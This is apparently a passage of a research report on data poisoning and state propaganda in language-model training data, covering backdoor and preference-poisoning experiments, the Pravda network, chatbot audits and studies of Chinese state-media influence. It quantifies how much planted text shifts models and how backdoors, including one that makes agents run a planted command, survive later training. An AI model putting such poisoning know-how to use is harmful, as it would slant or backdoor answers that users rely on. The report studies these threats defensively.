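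Converting the other rates from percentages to tokens shows that the two models in each pair below received about the same amount of planted text, although their corpora differed greatly in size.

| Parameters | Whole corpus | Planted tokens | Rise in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion tokens | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion tokens | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion tokens | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
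| 709 million | 28.4 billion tokens | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

The larger model was trained on 11 times as much other text, yet a similar amount of poison shifted its preferences about as much. So for company preferences too, at least before fine-tuning, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share. This weakens the simplest version of the competing-text argument. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Or the web may contain so few direct comparisons of these companies that c stayed small in every corpus. If the second explanation is right, the pattern would not hold for a heavily discussed political subject but might hold for an obscure treaty.

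The difference matters at commercial scale. An attacker who needed half a million tokens would have to plant about 500 web pages of 1,000 tokens each. Matching the 0.001 per cent share in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, would take 59 million tokens, or 59,000 pages. Matching the 0.1 per cent that Zhang and colleagues used for belief manipulation would take nearly 6 million pages. A government with a large press could perhaps supply that many, but a small group of activists could not easily.

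Reaching even the lowest of these amounts, about half a million tokens, would take some 10,000 comments of 50 tokens that all survive curation. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need roughly 8 million attempts. The training runs in their study each used only 40 planted texts, so each text must have appeared a couple of hundred times to reach 520,000 tokens. An attacker who varied the wording might get a different result.

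### What survives later training

The evidence on persistence is mixed, partly because researchers planted different behaviours and used different later training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish backdoor and one that made the model repeat its instructions both survived. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* wrongly lists that backdoor among the lasting effects.

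Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the Pythia model's tendency to switch to German. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers nearly eliminated it. However, that fine-tuning targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted may have no such examples.

A more recent study suggests the opposite. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus with a backdoor aimed at agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They then trained the models further in several clean stages. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, a model of 0.6 billion parameters produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1 per cent of test requests. The figure rose to 51.9 per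 cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. With the other kind of trigger, it was only 10.5 per cent even in the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The largest of these models still ran the planted command occasionally when the poisoned share was 0.0005 per cent, which is again half a million tokens. Allowing 32 attempts gives higher percentages than scoring a single attempt would, but it is a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. It would be a poor measure of slant, because a propagandist wants most answers to lean the same way.

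Larger models therefore retained this backdoor better than smaller ones, while in the Graf experiment they lost more of the company preference. One plausible reason is that later training includes many ordinary questions, which can overwrite a general preference, but no examples that contain the trigger. If so, fine-tuning protects somewhat against a broad slant but much less against one that appears only when a question mentions a certain name.

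### Political text and larger models

No public experiment appears to have planted a known amount of political text during pretraining and then measured the finished model's politics. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies planted bias, but it assumes a malicious model builder who can poison as much of the data as they like. Researchers have given an existing model extra training on Chinese state news, which shows that political text can change a model but not how much an outsider would have to plant.

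The planted texts in the preference experiments were questions with one-sided answers. Propaganda is more often news reports and commentary, from which a model would have to learn the position indirectly. There also seems to be no test of what happens when two sides plant opposing accounts of the same dispute, as governments fighting a border war might.

Scale is the other large gap. None of the poisoned pretraining runs described here used more than 13 billion parameters or 260 billion tokens, and Zhang and colleagues trained their models for only about 5 per cent of a full run. Independent researchers can rarely afford larger runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and check which ones remain at the end. A developer could also plant a harmless preference, such as for one invented brand over another,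 to find out whether a few hundred pages can shift a full-sized model's preferences.

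## Have states planted content for AI models, and has it worked?

Russian organisations have planned to influence chatbots, and chatbots have repeated false stories from Russian propaganda sites. When researchers could trace such an answer, the chatbot had usually found the story through web search. The published audits do not show that any model acquired a political slant from text that a state planted in its training data.

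### The Pravda network

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) that the sites seem to be fully automated and have no link to the Russian media outlets of the same name. The sites copy and translate material from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels, and publish nothing original.

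Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea whose owner used to work for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government. This shows who runs the sites, but not who ordered or paid for them.

The usual figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. It comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, an American nonprofit, counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours and multiplied the average by the 97 sites it knew of:

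213.4 × 97 ≈ 20,700 articles every 48 hours.

The project's own total is slightly lower, at 20,273, or more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough because the Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample. The true figure may well be higher, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The project took its sample in January and February 2025, though later accounts often present the 3.6 million as a count of articles published in 2024.

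DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst have counted more than 3.7 million articles published by the network in total, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) has counted more than 5.8 million from 87 sites since 2014. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports a finding by the German broadcaster NDR that the German edition had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but had fallen to about 100 a day in June 2026.

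### Did its operators have machines in mind?

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network's main audience was probably automated, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for the technique. It based the inference on the sites' design and how few people used them, without internal documents or statements from the operators. The sites had no search function, their photos and text overlapped, and scrolling often failed. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Of the 67 Telegram channels linked to the sites, only eight had more than 30 followers.

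The project also cited timing, saying the network's creators set it up in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. This is the weakest part of the case. A footnote in the same report dates the network to early 2022, NewsGuard to April 2022 and ISD to 2014. All three dates are before ChatGPT's release, although the network's operators could have changed their aims later.

Poor design and tiny audiences are consistent with other explanations. The project lists two, which it says could be true at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites and Wikipedia pick up their stories, or to make a claim more believable by having people see it in several places. Viginum found that the sites used search engine optimisation, which would serve all of these aims. DFRLab adds that republishing may help Russian outlets get around sanctions. A contractor may also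 simply be paid for volume, which an automated network can produce cheaply.

The clearest statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan has no proven role in running the network, but his remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, which makes the project's inference more plausible without confirming it.

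### Two audits

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, measured how often chatbots repeated the network's claims. It published the results in March 2025 in NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its analysts took 15 false claims that the Pravda sites had spread, such as that President Zelensky of Ukraine had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. They put each claim to ten chatbots in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. That gave

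10 chatbots × 15 claims × 3 prompts = 450 answers.

The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no useful response in the rest. In 56 answers, or 12 per cent, they linked to a Pravda article that made a false claim.

NewsGuard concluded that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. Its audit does not support this, because the chatbots cited only 92 different articles. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. Four days after publishing the audit, it launched a service that supplies AI companies with data for blocking foreign influence operations. That interest is a reason to look closely at how the company produced its numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong.

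A second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* and reached a very different result. On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city:

4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 instances × 13 prompts = 416 answers.

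Twenty-one answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) referred to Pravda sites, but only four of those used them to support a false claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation campaigns, though about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

### Why the results differ

The *Misinformation Review* researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters. Of NewsGuard's 450 prompts, 150 were "malign", and some of these included instructions meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. The headline figure combines the malign prompts with the two other styles. A chatbot's willingness to write a propaganda article on request is little evidence of what it tells people who ask sincerely.

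The wording of the prompts and the scoring are more likely causes of the gap in repetition than obscure subjects, which the second audit also used. Five of its 13 prompts came from NewsGuard and another five closely followed very specific Pravda stories. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution", whereas the second audit counted only answers that confirmed it. NewsGuard also tested chatbots from six more companies, and results varied between chatbots even within the second audit, where Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers. A company could also have blocked the Pravda sites after the publicity, in the roughly seven weeks between the audits, but neither audit tested this.

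The obscurity of the claims does explain the citations. All 34 references to Pravda sites came in response to narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or the researchers' own, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are topics with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate the search results. When a chatbot searches for an obscure claim, it may find only pages that promote that claim.

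The researchers treat this as evidence against grooming because, they argue, successful grooming would affect answers to all kinds of prompts. That test is questionable, because a propagandist would expect the most success where there are the fewest competing sources. An invented event also creates its own data void. Reputable newspapers had no reason to report that Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, so for a time the false story might have been nearly the only coverage. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a void deliberately. Data voids explain how the false stories reach chatbots, but not whether the publisher was targeting chatbots.

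The second audit also provides less evidence than its 416 answers suggest. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time they received the same prompt, so most of the repetitions added little information. The paper describes the study as preliminary.

Details in both audits suggest that the chatbots retrieved Pravda content from the web rather than learning it in training, though neither audit was designed to distinguish the two. One NewsGuard prompt asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump. A chatbot said they had and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March, so the article was less than two weeks old when the chatbot cited it, and a chatbot already in public use could hardly have been trained on it. In the second audit, nearly all the references to Pravda came from Copilot, which suggests that Copilot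 searched the web or chose its sources differently from the other chatbots.

### Later measurements

Audits since then have found chatbots using material from pro-Kremlin sources in anywhere from almost none to about 70 per cent of answers, depending mainly on the questions. According to Centrum.cz, NDR's journalists put 30 queries to chatbots, which cited Pravda in two cases. The British think tank Demos analysed about 3,000 answers from five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned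 sites in about 70 per cent of answers. The index, a nonprofit that assesses news sites, had chosen subjects that it knew lacked reliable coverage.

| Audit | Answers | Supported or repeated claims | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 34% | 15 false claims, in neutral, leading and malign wording |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 | 5% | 13 prompts, 10 of them narrow |
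| Demos, 2026 | about 3,000 | about 17% | Claims of one sanctioned organisation |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 256 | about 70% | Subjects chosen as data voids |

The rows do not form a trend because the index also counted contested claims, which may be partly true, while the other studies focused on false ones. But the index's result suggests that recent models with web search are still vulnerable when no reliable source has covered a subject.

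According to the Odessa Journal, NewsGuard later found that the share of leading chatbots' answers containing disinformation rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025. These figures appear to cover false news claims in general rather than retest the 15 Pravda claims. The results also depend heavily on which claims are tested. In a separate NewsGuard audit from mid-2024, chatbots repeated stories from Dougan's fake news sites 32 per cent of the time.

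All these audits used questions that researchers had chosen in advance, so they do not show how often ordinary users see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplies survey figures on chatbot use, Google search trends and an assumed number of answers per visit. The first step multiplies each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, but the project treats the resulting number of people as a number of monthly visits. The estimate is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude.

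### What has reached the training data

DFRLab searched the archives of Common Crawl to find out whether state propaganda had got into training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archives contained 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. DFRLab thinks the number rose suddenly because Common Crawl's software had begun to rate the site as more important.

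Links from other websites could cause such a rise, since Common Crawl favours well-connected sites. ISD found hundreds of web pages that cited the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to it on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, where users add context to posts. These links show that people used the sites as sources, but they are not evidence of coordinated editing, because an editor may cite a Pravda page without knowing what it is.

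Curation would remove many of the 40,000 pages. The filter results in *Anti-AI in the Wild* imply that FineWeb keeps roughly 30 per cent of English pages. At that rate about 12,000 Pravda pages would remain, or some 6 million tokens, assuming 500 per page. Removing duplicates would cut this further, since the network publishes the same article on many sites. What remained could still exceed the half a million tokens that shifted company preferences in small base models, although the Pravda articles are spread over very many subjects.

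DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, had memorised any state propaganda. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The training that turns a base model into an assistant would have interfered with this test.

The audit could not meaningfully test the Pravda network itself, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and nearly a year before Common Crawl began archiving the English site in quantity. The audit therefore shows that Pravda pages are available to developers who use Common Crawl, but not that any model has learned from them. DFRLab predicts that the pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". It cites the 250-document experiment as evidence of the wider threat, but that experiment concerned a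 backdoor that produced gibberish.

The test did work on a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The article promoted the false story that the United States ran secret biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the text was in Meta's training data, though it may have come from a site that had copied RT. It is much weaker evidence that the model would present the story as true when asked about the laboratories, and DFRLab did not report testing that.

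### Doppelgänger and Glassbridge

Doppelgänger is a Russian operation that publishes fake articles under the names of real Western newspapers. The Russian Presidential Administration set it up in 2022, according to *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian news site The Insider based on hacked correspondence. Its operators mainly wanted human attention. They kept a folder for the Presidential Administration that recorded when their work had been noticed, including posts by American politicians about a yacht Zelensky had supposedly bought. The folder also contained articles debunking the story, which suggests they counted any publicity as success. Lyndell judges that the operation has had more failures than successes.

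Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the operation, during 2023. DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of its text. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, but models tend to memorise text that they see many times, so Llama could also have been trained on the pages without being able to reproduce them. The failed test therefore cannot show that the text was absent from the training data or that it had no influence.

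Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media through websites posing as independent outlets. The sites load their articles with scripts, which Common Crawl does not run, so the pages that DFRLab checked in its archive contained no article text. Llama did not reproduce any of the text either. The operators presumably chose this design without thinking about crawlers.

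Press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, and some seem to have reached the model. Llama reproduced almost word for word an announcement by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, of a documentary about the Iraq War. The release had also gone out through PR Newswire, a commercial distributor, so Llama may not have learned it from the Glassbridge copy. Llama also reproduced the phone numbers of firms that had advertised on the Glassbridge sites. The two political texts that Llama is known to have memorised thus came from state broadcasters publishing under their own names.

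### Plans to "train" chatbots

The most direct evidence of intent comes from 73 leaked files of the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm whose founder, Ilya Gambashidze, helped set up Doppelgänger. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report on the files, describes plans for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots as well as readers.

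A planning document for Germany, dated 15 January 2026, set a target of editing 100 articles a month for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. It is unclear what the agency meant by "train", since an outsider cannot train a company's chatbot on demand. It may have meant publishing pages for crawlers or for retrieval, or it may have used a technical word to impress a client. Accounts of the plan differ. Baker and Bengani cite a statement that 200,000 pages had been created, while osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* describes sites still in preparation, with about 500 articles to be edited by hand each month.

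Most of the files carry no agency logo, but there are good reasons to think they are genuine. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed so, and historical internet records confirmed that 42 websites shown in screenshots of the agency's publishing system existed.

A second plan concerned Armenia, which held an election in June 2026. The agency proposed to copy Wikipedia, add false claims that a leading politician had committed crimes, and insert its own material into the most popular pages. Baker and Bengani found three sites registered in January that contained copied Wikipedia pages about Armenia. Their hosting company suspended them on 9 June, two days after the election. A site online for five months may still be included in several crawls. However, it would need links from other sites for crawlers to find it, and a developer who removes near-duplicates would probably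 discard many pages that differ from Wikipedia by only a few sentences.

Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that she was more worried about smaller languages than about English, because companies may have too few specialists who can spot manipulative sources in those languages. Planted pages would also compete with far less text in Armenian than in English.

Israel has also come under suspicion, after reports in 2025 of an Israeli contract with a company called Clock Tower X for work aimed at chatbots. Such a contract would be evidence of intent, like the Russian planning documents, but it would not show whether the work affected training data or chatbots' answers.

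The table grades the cases with evidence about the texts or plans themselves. "Effect" means a change in what a chatbot tells users, not just an ability to recite an article.

| Source | Intent to influence models | Presence in training data | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Inferred from the design of the sites and their small audience | About 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl; no suitable model tested | Shown through retrieval, not through training |
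| Social Design Agency's reference sites | Stated in leaked plans | Not established | Not established |
| Doppelgänger | Mainly aimed at people | Nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl; Llama could not reproduce them | Not established |
| Glassbridge | No sign of it in DFRLab's audit | Articles archived empty; some press releases probably reached Llama | Not established |
| RT | Not needed for its text to be collected | One article almost certainly in Llama's training data | Not tested |

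## Can state control of the media tilt a model without an attack?

State control of the media can probably tilt a model without an attack. A government that controls the press fills the web with its wording, and crawlers collect that text even if nobody in the government has thought about AI. Waight, Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence in *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies that *Nature* published in May 2026. They use "state-coordinated media" to mean news text that a government scripts or selects, whatever outlet prints it.

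Five of the six studies concern China, where such text can be traced. The researchers concede that each result could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional, unlike the Russian seeding campaigns.

### State wording in a public dataset

Waight and colleagues compared two collections of Chinese news with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

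To measure the overlap between two documents, they counted every sequence of five words and calculated

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i occurs in each document. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they are identical. The researchers treated 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 85.6 and 94.8 per cent of them contained copied text.

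About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched. The rate was similar for pages that mentioned football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent for pages about political leaders and institutions, depending on the keyword. Most matching pages shared only some passages with an official article.

Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. The list of official sites was incomplete, so the true share is probably higher. But a developer who blocked every listed site would still collect most of the state's wording.

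Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that state-scripted news was 41 times as common in the CulturaX dataset as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure counts state-scripted news by shared wording but Wikipedia by web address. When Waight and colleagues matched Wikipedia by wording too, the ratio fell to about 12. The 3.1 million documents that shared wording with state media are still nearly 80 times as many as the roughly 40,000 English Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, although CulturaX draws on many more years of crawling.

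### Phrases that commercial models can finish

The researchers then tested whether the commercial models behind ChatGPT and Claude had memorised state wording. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages. As DFRLab did with Llama, they gave each model the opening of a phrase, in this case the first ten words, and checked how it continued. They counted a continuation as memorised if changing fewer than 40 per cent of its characters would produce the original.

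Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. With a limit of 20 per cent, about half of the completions still counted. The state phrases were not easier to guess, since they had more possible endings than the ordinary phrases in a sample of CulturaX.

This is good evidence that the models saw the wording in training. It is weaker evidence of where they saw it, because the same phrases appear on thousands of ordinary pages. The models could also finish some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, and those passages are less likely to be stock phrases.

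### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text, then fine-tuned every copy on the same mostly English instructions. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model that had received only the fine-tuning. A score of 50 per cent would mean no change.

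After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. The two comparison corpora help show what caused the shift. The first contained other news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length, and tests whether any Chinese news coverage of the same subjects would have the same effect. The second was general Chinese web text of similar length, with pages resembling state-coordinated media removed, and tests the effect of training on more Chinese text.

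All three corpora made the answers more favourable, with the scripted news having the largest effect and the general web text the smallest. The table shows the answers to one question after 64,000 training examples.

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
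| Other state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country |

Each training example was at most 512 tokens long, so the first 6,400 came to no more than

6,400 × 512 ≈ 3.3 million tokens.

That is about six times the half-million tokens that shifted company preferences in Graf and colleagues' base models. The two experiments are hard to compare, though, because Llama was trained on the scripted news at the end of pretraining, with no other text mixed in. Models tend to retain more of what they are trained on last.

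One of *Nature*'s referees raised a similar objection. The referee argued that commercial models learn from a huge, varied corpus that mixes official text with neutral and critical pages, whereas this experiment trained a fairly small model on almost nothing but propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that official wording makes up a large share of the Chinese text about leaders and institutions, and that they had also trained copies of the model on other news and web text. The first point is fair, but the second does not answer the objection, because each copy was trained on only one kind of text and the experiment never tested a mix of scripted news and criticism. When Churina and colleagues mixed true and false statements, the true ones seemed to weaken the effect of the false ones.

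The researchers obtained similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was smaller when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Chinese instructions instead of English ones, so later training in Chinese may remove part of the slant. They say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, but they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

### The same question in Chinese and English

A model tends to draw more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. If state media had influenced commercial models, the models' answers about China should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer was originally in, chose the one more favourable to the subject of the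 question.

They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China, but 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, on other questions. Answers to Chinese prompts are therefore not simply more positive about everything.

The researchers then used GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges in a larger test. The tilt was greater in the larger model from each company:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
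|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable but not how much more favourable it was, so a model could score 88 per cent through small differences in tone.

The researchers had written the questions in this test themselves, and they were blunt, such as whether a leader was a dictator. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

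Such questions are uncommon. From a hand-coded sample, the researchers estimated that about 1.7 per cent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. Some 30 per cent of those, or about one Chinese conversation in 200, asked for information or an opinion. Requests for a school essay or a work document were more common, and the resulting text can also be slanted. WildChat's users agreed to share their chats in return for free access, so they may not be typical.

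### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the tilt, it should also appear for other countries with state-controlled media. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its official language. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

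The less free a country's press, the more often answers in the national language were more favourable to the country than answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, the Claude models' answers differed little between the two languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat more critical in the national language. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, especially for the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

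The researchers also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared, which suggests that the link depends on what a country's media publish about their own government. Questions in the languages of countries with little press freedom still drew somewhat more favourable answers about China. State media in those countries may praise China as well, but the study did not examine their coverage.

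### Do newer models still do it?

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the paper's authors, has since described a replication on current models, which has not been peer reviewed. In it, every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, one more than in the paper, lower press freedom went with more pro-government answers in the country's language relative to English. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

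Messing also found that newer models completed the memorised phrases at much higher rates, which suggests that two years of further safety work have not filtered the wording out. The increase does not show that developers now use a larger share of state text or that the models have become more slanted, because the rates also rose for ordinary web phrases, and larger models generally memorise more of their training text.

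DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both languages. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". A slant that appears equally in English is harder to attribute to Chinese web text alone, and DeepSeek also has to follow Chinese content rules.

### How strong is the causal claim?

The comparison with English measures the gap between two answers, neither of which is a neutral standard. If English-language coverage of China is unusually hostile, a fair answer in Chinese would look pro-government by comparison. Waight and colleagues checked for this in the 37-country study by comparing against Spanish and then Chinese instead of English for 30 per cent of the questions. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language. English coverage is therefore unlikely to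 have produced the whole pattern, but this check does not show which answer is more accurate.

People may also write more warmly about their own country in their own language, with no government involved. The 37-country result counts against this as the full explanation, because if it were, Danish or Finnish answers would tilt the same way as Turkmen ones. It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from praise under controlled media and how much from criticism under free media. Competing newspapers often find that bad news sells, so a free press could make a model harsher about the country's government than English sources are.

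Press freedom also tends to go with wealth, democracy and the amount of text available online, and even a correlation as strong as −0.89 cannot separate these causes. The developer's later training is another possible cause. If a company tests its model's political answers mainly in English, the answers in Uzbek may keep more of what the base model learned. The slant would then still come from the state's text, but the difference between the languages would partly reflect where the company had corrected it.

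A model used as a judge may also share the slant it is measuring. For the Chinese and English test, the researchers corrected the scores with a sample of human judgements, and the results barely changed. The 37-country study had no comparable human check. GPT-4o translated all the study's questions and answers, and a translation from Tajik or Maltese can easily alter the tone. The researchers excluded languages that GPT-4o handled poorly and had each pair judged in both English and the national language. For the Claude models, the pattern was somewhat weaker in the national language.

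There is strong evidence that the training data contains state wording, and reasonably strong evidence that such wording can tilt a model. It is an inference that this explains the behaviour of commercial chatbots, though the inference is better supported than similar ones about any of the Russian campaigns. A more direct test would be to train two models on CulturaX, one with the 3.1 million matching documents and one without. This would be expensive, but it would not require a company's cooperation because the dataset is public.

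### What censorship adds

A government can also tilt the data by removing text. Suppose that 1,000 pages discuss the river treaty, 300 of them repeating the official view and 700 disputing it. The official share is

300 / (300 + 700) = 30 per cent.

If censors have 600 of the critical pages deleted before a crawler visits, the share becomes

300 / (300 + 100) = 75 per cent,

although the government has published nothing new. To reach 75 per cent by publishing alone, it would need 2,100 pages in place of 300. Censorship can therefore change the balance with far less text, and the two methods reinforce each other. A developer can search a dataset for official phrases, but not for a page that somebody deleted before it was collected.

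Waight and colleagues repeated the 37-country analysis with censorship ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that compares political systems. Models again gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries whose governments more often block or filter political information online. The link was weaker for a government's technical ability to censor, which can differ from how much it censors. Haiti, for example, has little such ability but still has fairly limited media freedom.

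These ratings cannot isolate the effect of deletion, because governments that delete criticism usually publish propaganda as well. The Llama experiment only added text, so it does not measure that effect either. The arithmetic is a good reason to expect censorship to matter, but none of these six studies measures how much of the slant comes from missing text.

Paywalls may add to the effect of reputable news sites blocking AI crawlers. Independent newspapers need the income, while state media are publicly funded and want to be read. Waight and colleagues suggest that this leaves official text overrepresented in what crawlers can collect, even where nobody has deleted anything.

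### Languages concentrated in one country

A government has the most influence over a model's answers in a language that few people speak outside its country. Spanish-language text comes from some twenty countries, so no single government controls most of it. Nearly all news in Turkmen comes from Turkmenistan, whose press is among the least free in the 37-country study. Chinese falls between the two, with about 71 per cent of its speakers living in mainland China. Waight and colleagues expect the greatest influence where an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country.

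The researchers tested the idea on a subject that has little to do with propaganda: the ages at which health ministries recommend childhood vaccines. They asked three models about this in the main languages of 59 countries and looked at recommendations that differed from the American ones. GPT-4o's estimated chance of giving a country's own schedule rose from 8 per cent when 60 per cent of the language's speakers lived there to 16.8 per cent when 98 per cent did.

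In the same test, the models gave the American age for 50.8 to 68.8 per cent of the doses for which a country's own recommendation was different. This did not require any government to control the press. American material is probably so common in the training data that it outweighs a smaller country's advice, even when the user asks in that country's language.

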